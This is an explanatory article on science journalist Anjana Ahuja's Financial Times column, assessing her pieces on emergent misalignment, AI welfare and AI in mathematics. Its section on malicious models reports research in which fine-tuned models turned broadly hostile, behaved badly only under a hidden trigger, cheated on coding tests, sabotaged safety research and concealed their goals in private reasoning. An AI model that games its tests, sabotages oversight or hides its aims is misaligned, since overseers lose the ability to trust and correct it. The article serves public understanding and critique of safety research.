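# Anjana Ahuja's Financial Times science column on AI risk and biosecurity

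## Who is Anjana Ahuja, and what does her column cover?

Anjana Ahuja is a British science journalist who writes a weekly opinion column on science, health and technology for the Financial Times (FT). She trained as a physicist, spent the first part of her career at The Times, and has co-written two books, one about leadership and one about the Covid-19 pandemic. Artificial intelligence (AI) and biosecurity are two of her many subjects. Of 47 columns listed under her name between January 2025 and February 2026, three are about AI and five are about vaccines or infectious disease.

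### Career

Ahuja went to a comprehensive school in Essex, then studied physics at Imperial College London and stayed for a PhD in space physics. Her research used measurements of the Sun's magnetic field from Ulysses, a spacecraft that flew over the Sun's poles, according to *Anjana Ahuja*, a profile on the website of the British charity Speakers for Schools. The Times hired her as a graduate trainee in 1994. She became a feature writer and wrote Science Notebook, a weekly column that covered science, medicine and technology, much as her FT column does now.

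In her first book, *Selected* (2010), she and the psychologist Mark van Vugt trace human leadership to its evolutionary origins. Her second, *Spike* (2021), is an account of the pandemic written with Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity.

The start of the FT column is harder to date. Speakers for Schools calls her a former Times columnist and a contributing writer at the FT, but doesn't say when she moved. ESWI's *Anjana Ahuja*, a biography from a European scientific group on influenza, describes a weekly FT column on science, technology and global health. It was probably written around 2022, because it mentions a prize shortlist from that year. The Association of British Science Writers' *Award Winners 1966-2023* credits her 2021 prize to a piece "Freelance for the Financial Times", so she was writing opinion for the paper as an outside contributor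 by 2021 at the latest.

That 2021 prize was for Opinion Piece or Editorial of the Year, for a column in which she asked whether early booster shots would do more good if they went to people with no protection. She won the same award in 2023 for a column that warned against drawing science into the debate over asylum seekers. In 2025 she was a finalist with a column on how courts misunderstand statistics. The judges called it "Balanced, well-informed, and careful", according to AlphaGalileo's *UK’s leading science journalism awards* (2025), though AlphaGalileo later announced that the prize had gone to Oliver Morton of The Economist. She had also won Best Science Commentator at the Comment Awards in 2013. All three FT columns are about how governments or courts handle scientific evidence. ESWI also lists Ahuja as a trustee of Sense About Science, a small charity that promotes the use of evidence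 in policy and public life.

### What kind of text the column is

Ahuja's column is opinion. She discussed this in *In conversation Anjana Ahuja on three decades of science journalism*, an interview with the Oxford student newspaper The Oxford Blue that probably dates from late November 2025. She said she corrects factual errors because the FT is a paper of record, but if readers dislike her conclusion, she points out that the column is "labelled opinion".

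FT reporters write the paper's news coverage separately, and the paper states its own position in unsigned editorials headed "The FT View". In May 2026, for example, the FT ran an editorial on Ebola whose one-sentence summary blamed aid cuts and American hostility to global public health for endangering everyone, according to QOSHE, a website that indexes newspaper columns. Ahuja has made similar criticisms of American health policy, but the editorial gives the newspaper's view and is not evidence of hers.

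Newspaper editors usually write headlines and standfirsts, so a word such as "alarming" in a standfirst may not be the columnist's own.

Ahuja told The Oxford Blue that she opens a column with something startling or intriguing, tells the story without jargon, releases the facts gradually, and makes sure readers take something away. She says FT readers "may not be scientists, but they can follow logic". She chooses subjects that are new and matter globally. It also helps if she learns something she immediately wants to tell her husband or children. As she writes, she imagines her worst critic and works out what objections that person would raise.

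Ahuja's May 2026 column *Can geoengineering avert a climate catastrophe?* has all of this in about 700 words. It begins with a pun ("Dam that strait") and moves to a new paper by Jelle Soons and Henk Dijkstra of Utrecht University. They simulated a dam across the Bering Strait, between Alaska and Siberia, and found that under certain conditions it could prevent the collapse of a system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north. Ahuja explains the currents, quotes a Met Office scientist who had no part in the study on what a weakening would do, and then quotes Soons, who told her about the moment the simulation worked. She then turns to the difficulties. A dam built when the currents are already weak could make things worse, the Met Office does not advocate geoengineering, and a closed strait would block shipping and the migration of mammals. In the last sentence, she calls the project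 costly, speculative and politically impossible, but says the researchers deserve credit for it because it reminds people to keep the climate commitments they have already made.

Ahuja's columns don't always start from a study. *As Trump scares off US scientists, China is racing ahead*, published in the Financial Times in about April 2026, starts from a Reuters investigation into Chinese research ships, whose seabed mapping has both civilian and military uses. It then moves on to China's research spending and the number of science graduates it produces, with new interviews with William Matthews and Kerry Brown, two academics at King's College London. When Ahuja cites Brown's institute, she notes in brackets that it has been criticised for taking money from a donor with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. She again ends with a judgement, this time the harsh one that the United States is abdicating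 scientific leadership while China takes its place.

These two columns appear in English on the FT's Chinese site without a byline, only the line "The writer is a science commentator". Attributing them to Ahuja is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The method and range of subjects match hers, and the geoengineering column appeared on a Wednesday. Of the 47 columns listed under her name, 45 came out on a Wednesday or Thursday.

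A column of seven hundred words has enough room to report one finding, test it against an outside expert and draw a moral, but little room to compare a study with the rest of its literature. A column that rests on one new paper is therefore only as sound as that paper. Ahuja's views can also change. She told The Oxford Blue that she once argued against a sugar tax, out of a libertarian dislike of being told what to eat, but would now probably support one. She changed her mind after coming to better understand how commercial interests shape diets and how many people lack the money, time or shops to eat well. When the science is unsettled, she favours saying openly that her understanding could change. The date of each AI column matters, because the technology has moved much faster than the evidence on sugar.

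### How much of it is about AI and biosecurity

QOSHE's *Anjana Ahuja* is the best available list of her recent work, with the date, headline and standfirst of 47 FT columns from 8 January 2025 to 25 February 2026. The table places each column in one group by its main subject, judged from the headline and standfirst.

| Main subject | Columns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, environment, geology and food | 10 | sinking cities; a looming rice crisis; mining in Greenland |
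| Politics and practice of science | 8 | Elon Musk and the Royal Society; the exodus of PhDs from the US government |
| Medicine, apart from vaccines and infection | 7 | blood tests for cancer; autism; Alzheimer's disease |
| Society, human genetics and technology other than AI | 7 | daylight saving; brain-reading tattoos; Europe's "drone wall" |
| Vaccines and infectious disease | 5 | mRNA technology; the origins of the Black Death |
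| Space, physics and chemistry | 4 | the Artemis Moon programme; black hole stars |
| Artificial intelligence | 3 | mathematics; malicious models; data centres in space |
| Animal minds | 3 | reasoning in chimpanzees; talking to other species |
| **Total** | **47** | |

Some of these columns could be classified differently. One that calls the United States a rogue state in climate science is under politics here but would fit just as well under climate. The classification is more certain for the small groups, which are the ones that matter for AI and biosecurity.

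The list may also be incomplete. It spans 60 weeks, counting the first and last, so a column that never missed a week would have produced about 60 pieces. Holidays probably explain part of the shortfall (nothing appears between 7 August and 3 September 2025), but QOSHE may also have missed some columns. The count cannot be extended through the rest of 2026 in the same way, because QOSHE's general list of FT opinion from May 2026 shows headlines without the columnists' names. The two unsigned columns from that spring are about geoengineering and China's scientific rise, so neither would add to the AI or biosecurity totals.

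The column's main concern in this period is arguably how the people now in power in Washington treat science. Seven of the 47 headlines or standfirsts name Donald Trump, his Maga movement, Elon Musk, the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr or the United States itself as a problem for research or public health. That is more than twice as many as are about AI, and the seven cover medicine, vaccines and climate as well as politics.

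Biosecurity means measures against harm from dangerous organisms, whether they spread naturally, escape from a laboratory or are released deliberately. It includes vaccines, disease surveillance and laboratory security. Three of the five columns fit that definition, and all three concern political and public support for vaccines. They cover the threat to mRNA research (March 2025), Kennedy and the anti-vaccine movement (July) and medical misinformation (September). Of the other two, the Black Death column is about history, and a February 2026 column is about the shingles vaccine's possible effect on dementia. No headline or standfirst in the list mentions a laboratory leak, an engineered pathogen or plans for the next pandemic.

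The AI columns also number three, and they have little in common. One asked in June 2025 whether ChatGPT could win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and another considered in December whether data centres could move into space. Only the one in between, from 3 September 2025, has a headline about dangerous behaviour by AI systems. It needs some vocabulary:

- A large language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT runs on models of this type.
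- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. A company might fine-tune a general model on its own customer emails so that the replies match its house style.
- Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the lack of it. A programming assistant that deletes a failing test, when its user wanted the fault repaired, is misaligned in a small way.

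Ahuja told The Oxford Blue, "I try not to write about AI three weeks in a row." Judging by the headlines, she has kept to that, since her three AI columns are about three months apart. But AI probably turns up in more of her columns than those three in 47, usually in support of an argument about something else. The interview also discusses a column from the previous week about a Harvard course that teaches students unsolved problems, almost certainly the one listed for 20 November 2025 as "For scientists, the right questions are often the hardest". Neither the headline nor the standfirst mentions AI, but Ahuja told the interviewer that the course raises the question of how to train scientists when machines can retrieve so much at the touch of a button. The China column includes among its examples DeepSeek, the low-cost Chinese model that unsettled American technology companies in January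 2025.

The phrase "existential risk" appears in none of the 47 headlines and standfirsts. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. Covid-19 killed millions of people and came nowhere near that scale. Some AI researchers think that advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe, and so could an engineered pandemic. The phrase's absence is weak evidence about Ahuja's own view, because a column can raise a subject that its headline omits. The list also covers only 14 months, starting in 2025, after the pandemic and more than two years of public argument about ChatGPT.

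## What does she say about the dangers of advanced AI?

Ahuja's main column on dangerous AI is *How AI models can optimise for malice* (September 2025), about language models that turned malicious after fine-tuning. She concludes that current safety measures can't reliably stop AI assistants from "going rogue". In an earlier column, *Should we be fretting over AI's feelings?* (November 2024), she asked whether AI systems might become conscious, and concluded that she was more worried about people growing attached to machines than about machines suffering.

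Ahuja opens the 2024 column with existential risk, describing a robot army that turns on its creators and autonomous business systems that calculate the world would run better without people. She presents these as the usual way of discussing the subject, without endorsing or disputing them, and then moves on to consciousness. She doesn't estimate the chance of extinction or back a particular law in either column.

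### The column on malicious models

Ahuja begins with an experiment by Truthful AI, an AI safety non-profit in Berkeley. A team led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with flaws that a hacker could exploit (insecure code). The models then gave violent or illegal answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The answers included claims that AI should enslave or exterminate humans, a suggestion that an unhappy wife hire a hitman, and a dinner party guest list with Nazis on it. The team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

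Evans told Ahuja that he first thought the result was a mistake. She adds that the team got a similar effect from "evil" numbers such as 666, and that OpenAI got one by fine-tuning a model on wrong information about car maintenance. When researchers asked that model for ways to get rich quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, setting up a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting cash. According to Ahuja, OpenAI says that bad data brings out a "bad boy persona" in the assistant and that retraining can steer it back. She also interviewed Anna Soligo, a researcher at Imperial College London who helped to replicate the effect with poor medical and financial advice. Soligo worries that other dangerous changes could also surprise researchers, since nobody predicted this one.

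Ahuja admits the malfunctions look "almost cartoonish" today. One model, when asked for an inspiring AI character from science fiction, chose AM, the computer that tortures the last humans in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". But she also points to the rush to put capable systems into high-stakes settings, and she ends the column with the line "We have mouths and we must scream."

The copy on the FT's Chinese site has the same anonymous byline as the two columns from spring 2026. A blog's repost of 26 September 2025 includes Ahuja's name, which makes it a little safer to attribute those two columns to her as well.

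### How accurately she reports the research

Ahuja credits Quanta Magazine for part of the story, and her account of the experiment matches its article *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples in which someone asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They originally wanted to find out whether models can describe their own habits. The model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40, so the researchers looked for misbehaviour. It refused to give them a recipe for napalm, and gave malicious answers only when they tried more innocuous questions.

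Her figure of "about one in five" is correct for a selection of questions, on which GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, but the rate fell to 5.9% on a larger set. The version not trained on insecure code almost never gave such answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers specifically asked it for code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight models and thirteen training sets, warns against reducing the effect to a single score, since the rate depends on the data, the model and the training set-up.

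The word "optimise", which Ahuja uses in both the headline and the text, is harder to defend. A system that optimises for malice would pursue harm consistently, but these models mostly behaved well. "They're not coherent," Evans told Quanta. Ahuja also quotes a "shocked blogger" on the models' "general stereotypical evilness". The blogger is the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and in the same passage of *On Emergent Misalignment* he says that the evilness isn't strategic and that the models produce whatever would sound most evil at that moment.

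Ahuja leaves out the control experiments, which are the best reason to take the result seriously. Evans explained in a 2026 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that the misalignment disappeared when his team trained GPT-4o on nearly the same examples with the flaws removed. It also mostly disappeared when the flaws stayed but the user asked for them, say for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. Evans thinks the model has to recognise that the assistant is deceiving a naive user, which might be why weaker models showed less misalignment. In another test, the team trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, and those models were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

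She is least accurate about the survey. She writes that the team polled AI experts before publication "to see if any could predict emergent misalignment; none did". But Evans, in a description Mowshowitz quotes, says researchers read a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be, so they weren't asked for predictions. They found the real results "highly surprising" overall, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans, as The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* also reports. That overall rating doesn't show that none of them expected the effect. Evans has described the survey just as loosely, though, telling 80,000 Hours that his team "tried to ask people if they could predict the result".

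The error matters a little, because Soligo's warning depends on how unforeseeable the effect was. Researchers have since made some progress in anticipating it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question lay to the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more evil answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. That helps someone who already knows the training data are harmful, but it wouldn't have warned anyone in 2024 that insecure code would lead to praise for Nazis.

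### What OpenAI meant by a persona

Ahuja's paragraph on OpenAI is based on *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the activity inside a language model into many separate features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after the bad fine-tuning, picked out those that had become more active, and turned individual features up or down. The strongest effect came from a feature that normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, which they named the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better.

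They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice about cars, so training on such advice makes the model more likely to imitate a villain in other ways too. Evans similarly argues that an assistant that is malicious about Python code but decent about everything else would be a very odd personality, and that the training text will contain few examples of one.

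Ahuja's phrase "bad boy persona" comes from a different part of the study, in which Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for insecure code. The phrase appeared in the reasoning the model generated before answering. Evans advises against reading much into the phrase.

Researchers disagree about whether personas are the right explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models and found similar features in all of them. In one model, turning up a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while features chosen at random had almost no effect. But Li and colleagues found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one damaged model to another, and argue that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona.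 Ahuja was right to attribute the explanation to the company rather than present it as settled.

### Whether deployed assistants could go rogue

Ahuja moves quickly from the experiment to the claim that "current AI safety protocols cannot reliably prevent digital assistants from going rogue", which the experiment didn't test. Betley and Evans took working models and deliberately trained them on bad examples, which an ordinary user of ChatGPT can't do. A deployed assistant could develop the same behaviour only if bad examples got into a company's training data by accident or sabotage, or if the company's normal training rewarded bad behaviour without anyone noticing.

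Some of OpenAI's results make accidental misalignment look unlikely. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and saw mild misalignment only when about 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. A company would probably notice that much bad data. The researchers could also reverse the misalignment with little extra training. After 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave bad answers 0.1% of the time, and a similar amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%. They warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove. Text written by people also seems less dangerous than text written by AI. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same pages did.

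Betley and Evans have since found a serious problem with both dilution and retraining. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, under 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer like a piece of code, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Retraining on as many as 10,000 good examples didn't solve this either, and models that passed the usual tests still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training data. Ahuja's remark that retraining can steer a model "back towards virtue" is a fair report of what OpenAI said in 2025, but it now looks too hopeful.

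The best evidence that the effect can arise in something like normal training appeared two months after her column. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, without doing the real task. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the researchers used a set-up close to Anthropic's standard coding training but made it possible to cheat on some tasks. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. When the researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. When asked about its goals, it wrote a plan in its private notes to hide its interest in reward, then described itself as a harmless assistant.

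The set-up was still partly artificial, since the researchers gave the model hints about how to cheat. But the finding has held up in an independent test. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 a set of 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and again hinted at ways round them. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time and scored higher on tests of misalignment, which included opportunities to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. In OpenAI's earlier, milder result, a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight, but it didn't become broadly malicious.

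Anthropic also found that if the instructions during training say cheating is acceptable, the model still cheats, but the cheating doesn't spread into wider misbehaviour. The idea is that the model no longer learns to see itself as a rule-breaker. Jose and Stastny got the same benefit, though they mention another group that tried the method on other models and found none. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on fine-tuning with bad examples and found that it can leave hidden misalignment, which a prompt resembling the original instruction brings out. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach a model in advance that cheating was acceptable, using about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as useful to developers. The model approved of cheating in interviews, as they intended, but after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

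*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that a model can learn to cheat when just 1% of its training examples contain cheating. The cheating came back in later training and spread to other tasks.

Evans also gives an example from outside the laboratory experiments. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, however harmful, so that staff can measure what a model could do without safeguards. Some of Anthropic's turned out to be somewhat malicious themselves, which the company hadn't intended or known about. Anthropic doesn't release these models to the public, but it uses them to develop new models.

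Some researchers think the phenomenon is more fragile than these studies suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small details of the training data, such as the length of the answers, largely explained why its damaged models seemed to recover almost at once. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that the effect appears late in training, after the model has learned its task, and that it was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. If this is right, a company could avoid much of the effect by stopping training earlier. The size threshold probably depends on the data, however. Vetter and colleagues saw misaligned answers at rates of 17% to 35% in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters trained on subtly bad medical, legal and security advice.

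In September 2025, Ahuja had little evidence for a claim about deployed assistants. The evidence is stronger now, at least for the word "reliably", because normal-looking training can produce the problem and each of the remedies sometimes fails or hides it. But none of these studies found a publicly released assistant that had turned broadly malicious by accident, and "going rogue" is still a better description of what researchers can provoke than of anything customers have encountered.

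Ahuja doesn't mention a more hopeful interpretation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He said the insecure-code result was possibly the best AI news of 2025 up to that point. As Mowshowitz quotes him, he reasoned that if training a model to write bad code also makes it cruel, then good code and kindness must be linked inside the model. That link might keep AI systems well behaved for longer and let people get more use out of them before things went wrong. Yudkowsky called this extremely speculative and didn't think it changed the eventual outcome.

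### The column on AI's feelings

The 2024 column is about AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests or feelings that people ought to consider. It followed Anthropic's appointment of an AI welfare researcher that September and the recent publication of a report, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, by a group of philosophers and AI researchers. The group came from Eleos AI, an AI welfare think-tank, and several universities, and included David Chalmers of New York University and Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics.

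Ahuja quotes the report's central claim that there is "a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious and/or robustly agentic" in the near future, and would therefore matter morally. Robust agency is roughly the ability to set and pursue one's own goals. She then writes that the report doesn't claim AI consciousness is "possible or imminent", only that there is substantial uncertainty about it. That is a slip, because the report does call it a realistic possibility, though she is right that it doesn't predict conscious machines.

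The group's argument is largely an analogy with animals. Ignorance of what animals feel made factory farming possible. Britain extended legal protection to crabs, lobsters and octopuses only in 2022, partly because of Birch's work. Intuition can lead people to see human traits where there are none and to deny them where they exist. The group therefore wants companies to take the question seriously, scientists to look for ways to investigate it, and policymakers to start thinking about it, perhaps with the help of citizens' assemblies. According to the essay *Why So Emotional, Claude?*, the group also recommends trusting evidence about how a system works inside over evidence from its behaviour, because a language model can act out feelings it doesn't have.

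Ahuja sought an outside opinion from Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness. He thinks real artificial consciousness is "unlikely, but not impossible", because he believes the sense of self depends on biology and is more than computation. But he accepts that he could be wrong, and says that would mean an "ethical catastrophe", with new forms of suffering on an industrial scale. He concludes that nobody should try to build a conscious machine. He disagrees with the report about how likely machine consciousness is, but he is at least as worried about the consequences.

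Ahuja herself complains that the companies are racing to make machines more intelligent and more like people while worrying that the machines will become too intelligent and too like people. Given what is at stake, she finds it remarkable that there isn't more external oversight of where the technology is heading. She doesn't say who should provide it or what powers they should have.

She thinks the illusion of consciousness is the more immediate danger. Her examples are a Google engineer who lost his job in 2022 after saying the company's chatbot showed signs of sentience, and Anthropic's "character training", which gives its model traits such as thoughtfulness. If companies make machines seem human, people may spend their limited moral attention on things that can't care for them in return, and neglect the relationships that matter. She worries less about machines learning to feel than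 about "human minds losing the capacity to care".

This is the most personal argument in either column and the one with the least evidence behind it. Ahuja cites no study in which people who became attached to a chatbot cared less about other people, and she calls her own intuition flawed. Her example of the crabs and lobsters arguably counts against her, because Britain extended moral concern to them without any obvious damage to human relationships. But her argument doesn't depend on whether machines can feel, because a convincing imitation of feeling would be enough to cause the harm she describes.

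Anthropic has continued to work on the question since then. Eleos AI has interviewed its Claude models about their preferences and wellbeing, according to *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, whose author wonders whether this is like a pastry chef asking a croissant if it's flaky. Robert Long, who runs Eleos, accepts that a model's reports about itself deserve some scepticism but still thinks it's worth asking. Anthropic has also studied what happens inside Claude when it seems to express joy or despair. According to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions*, the researchers concluded that these displays do more than repeat patterns from the training data, since they help the model solve complex problems and sometimes lead it to make irrational decisions. They found no evidence of genuine feelings like those of humans. In both cases the company was examining its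 own product, alone or with a partner, which falls short of the external oversight Ahuja asked for.

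## What does she expect AI to do to science?

Ahuja's fullest answer is about mathematics. In *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (June 2025), she wrote that the day a machine won the subject's most famous prize still felt "reassuringly distant", but that AI might leave the world with fewer young mathematicians. AI then advanced much faster than she expected. By November 2026 it had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which she had named in the column as a famous unsolved problem. Her worry about young people has held up better, though mathematicians now give somewhat different reasons for it. In December 2025, she wrote about the harm that AI data centres in orbit could do to astronomy and to the satellites that monitor weather and climate.

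### The meeting in Berkeley

Ahuja starts the 2025 column with Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, who spent a weekend that May at the Berkeley offices of Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Epoch had invited 30 mathematicians to write problems that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, could not solve. The problems were for the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics.

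FrontierMath originally had three tiers, running from undergraduate to research level, and Epoch paid mathematicians up to $1,000 for each problem. By April 2025 an OpenAI model could solve about a fifth of them, so Epoch began a fourth tier of 50 problems. Ahuja says these would take top academics weeks or months. Epoch's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives a lower estimate of several hours of a specialist's time for a typical FrontierMath problem and several days for the hardest. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number. A model can reason at length and run code before it answers, but only the answer counts, so a high score doesn't show that it can write a proof.

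Contributors kept the problems secret because if a problem and its solution leaked onto the internet and into a model's training text, the model could repeat the answer. They used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and everyone at the meeting signed a non-disclosure agreement. Yang-Hui He recalled needing a security card to visit the toilet.

The model solved some of the problems in minutes. Yang-Hui He was most impressed by how well it found obscure but critical papers, and compared it to "a very, very good graduate student". He still won $1,500 for a problem it couldn't solve. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia, who also consulted for Epoch, called the results "frightening".

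Ono's remark also appears in Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, where he is talking about one particular problem. He had given o4-mini what he considered an open question in number theory, suitable for a PhD. It read the literature for two minutes, practised on a simpler version and had the right answer within about ten minutes. Ahuja leaves out that the group did find ten problems the model couldn't solve. She also leaves out a warning from Yang-Hui He, her main interviewee, who told Scientific American that o4-mini had mastered "proof by intimidation", because it sounds so confident that people are scared to question it. Both mathematicians worried that others would trust it too much.

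### The dispute over OpenAI's funding

Ahuja reports that Epoch apologised in January 2025 for failing at first to disclose that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. People suspected that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage. The arrangement went further than her one sentence suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about it.

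OpenAI's access to the problems doesn't prove that it trained its models on them, and later results give little sign of an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch had kept from OpenAI and 25% of those OpenAI could see. On the easier tiers, it solved 42% of the withheld problems and 52% of those OpenAI could see. Neither difference was statistically significant.

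The test also had errors that nobody mentioned in 2025. Epoch found them in 42% of the problems and released a corrected version in June 2026. In Tier 4, it repaired 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

### How distant the medal was

On the corrected Tier 4, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Pro scores 19.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem in a run by Epoch, listed in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. AI models took about 16 months to solve all the problems that 30 specialists had met to make AI-proof.

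But mathematicians win the Fields Medal for new mathematics, and FrontierMath problems already have answers. The problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, also have known answers. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score there a month after Ahuja's column. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems and that only 26 of the 630 human competitors did better.

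The first original results that impressed specialists came in the spring of 2026. In April, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem Paul Erdős had posed in 1966 about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Experts had approached the problem through probability theory, but ChatGPT kept to the original formulation and found a route they had missed (Castelvecchi, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, 2026). In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's much better-known unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be the same distance apart. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said he would have accepted the result for any journal "without hesitation" (The Washington Post, *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, 2026).

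The Riemann hypothesis, the problem Ahuja had named, came next. It dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error is never much bigger than the square root of that number. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. He proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at numbers whose real part is exactly one half.

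In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the Riemann hypothesis as no closer to a solution. An Anthropic employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it, and the model had instead produced a result on a related question. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), by October AI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had worked through the argument.

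On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis itself. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

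Ahuja wrote correctly that the Riemann hypothesis was one of six problems still carrying a $1mn prize. AI has solved a second of the six, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released a solution in September 2026, and that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

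No machine has won a Fields Medal, and the rules have no provision for one. The International Mathematical Union awards it every four years to mathematicians under 40. The 2026 ceremony took place in July, before the Riemann proof, and the next is due in 2030. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi he hoped that by then AI and mathematicians could win one jointly. If Ahuja meant the award itself, she may be right for some years yet. But "reassuringly distant" was wrong within 18 months as a judgement of what AI could do. The standfirst, which QOSHE's list preserves, came closer with its warning that new models "could soon pose a threat to the world's top mathematicians".

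Her mistake was common. In May 2026, Luong said that a hundred-page proof was still beyond Google's models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that a week before the proof was announced, forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035.

### Whether there will be fewer mathematicians

Ahuja's second claim is more tentative. She imagines universities cutting graduate programmes and closing mathematics departments because machines can do the work. That would shrink the pool of future medallists and leave fewer people to work on problems like the Riemann hypothesis. She gives no figures on student numbers or funding. Her example has also aged badly, because one mathematician and a language model have now done what she feared too few people would be left to try.

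But senior mathematicians share the underlying worry. At an OpenAI meeting in August 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics", which described a future in which AI produces so much advanced research that nobody has much reason to support human experts. The Washington Post reports that he thinks this outcome is unlikely but wants the profession to act. Tsimerman, who helped organise the meeting, had announced at the ceremony where he received his Fields Medal that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety.

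Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, thinks cuts to graduate funding have already begun. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, a panel discussion from July, he argued that people hostile to scholarship are using AI as a pretext, and called it a "Trojan horse for anti-intellectualism". The effects fit Ahuja's scenario, but the cause is different, because a department can lose its students when politicians believe machines have replaced mathematicians, whether or not they have.

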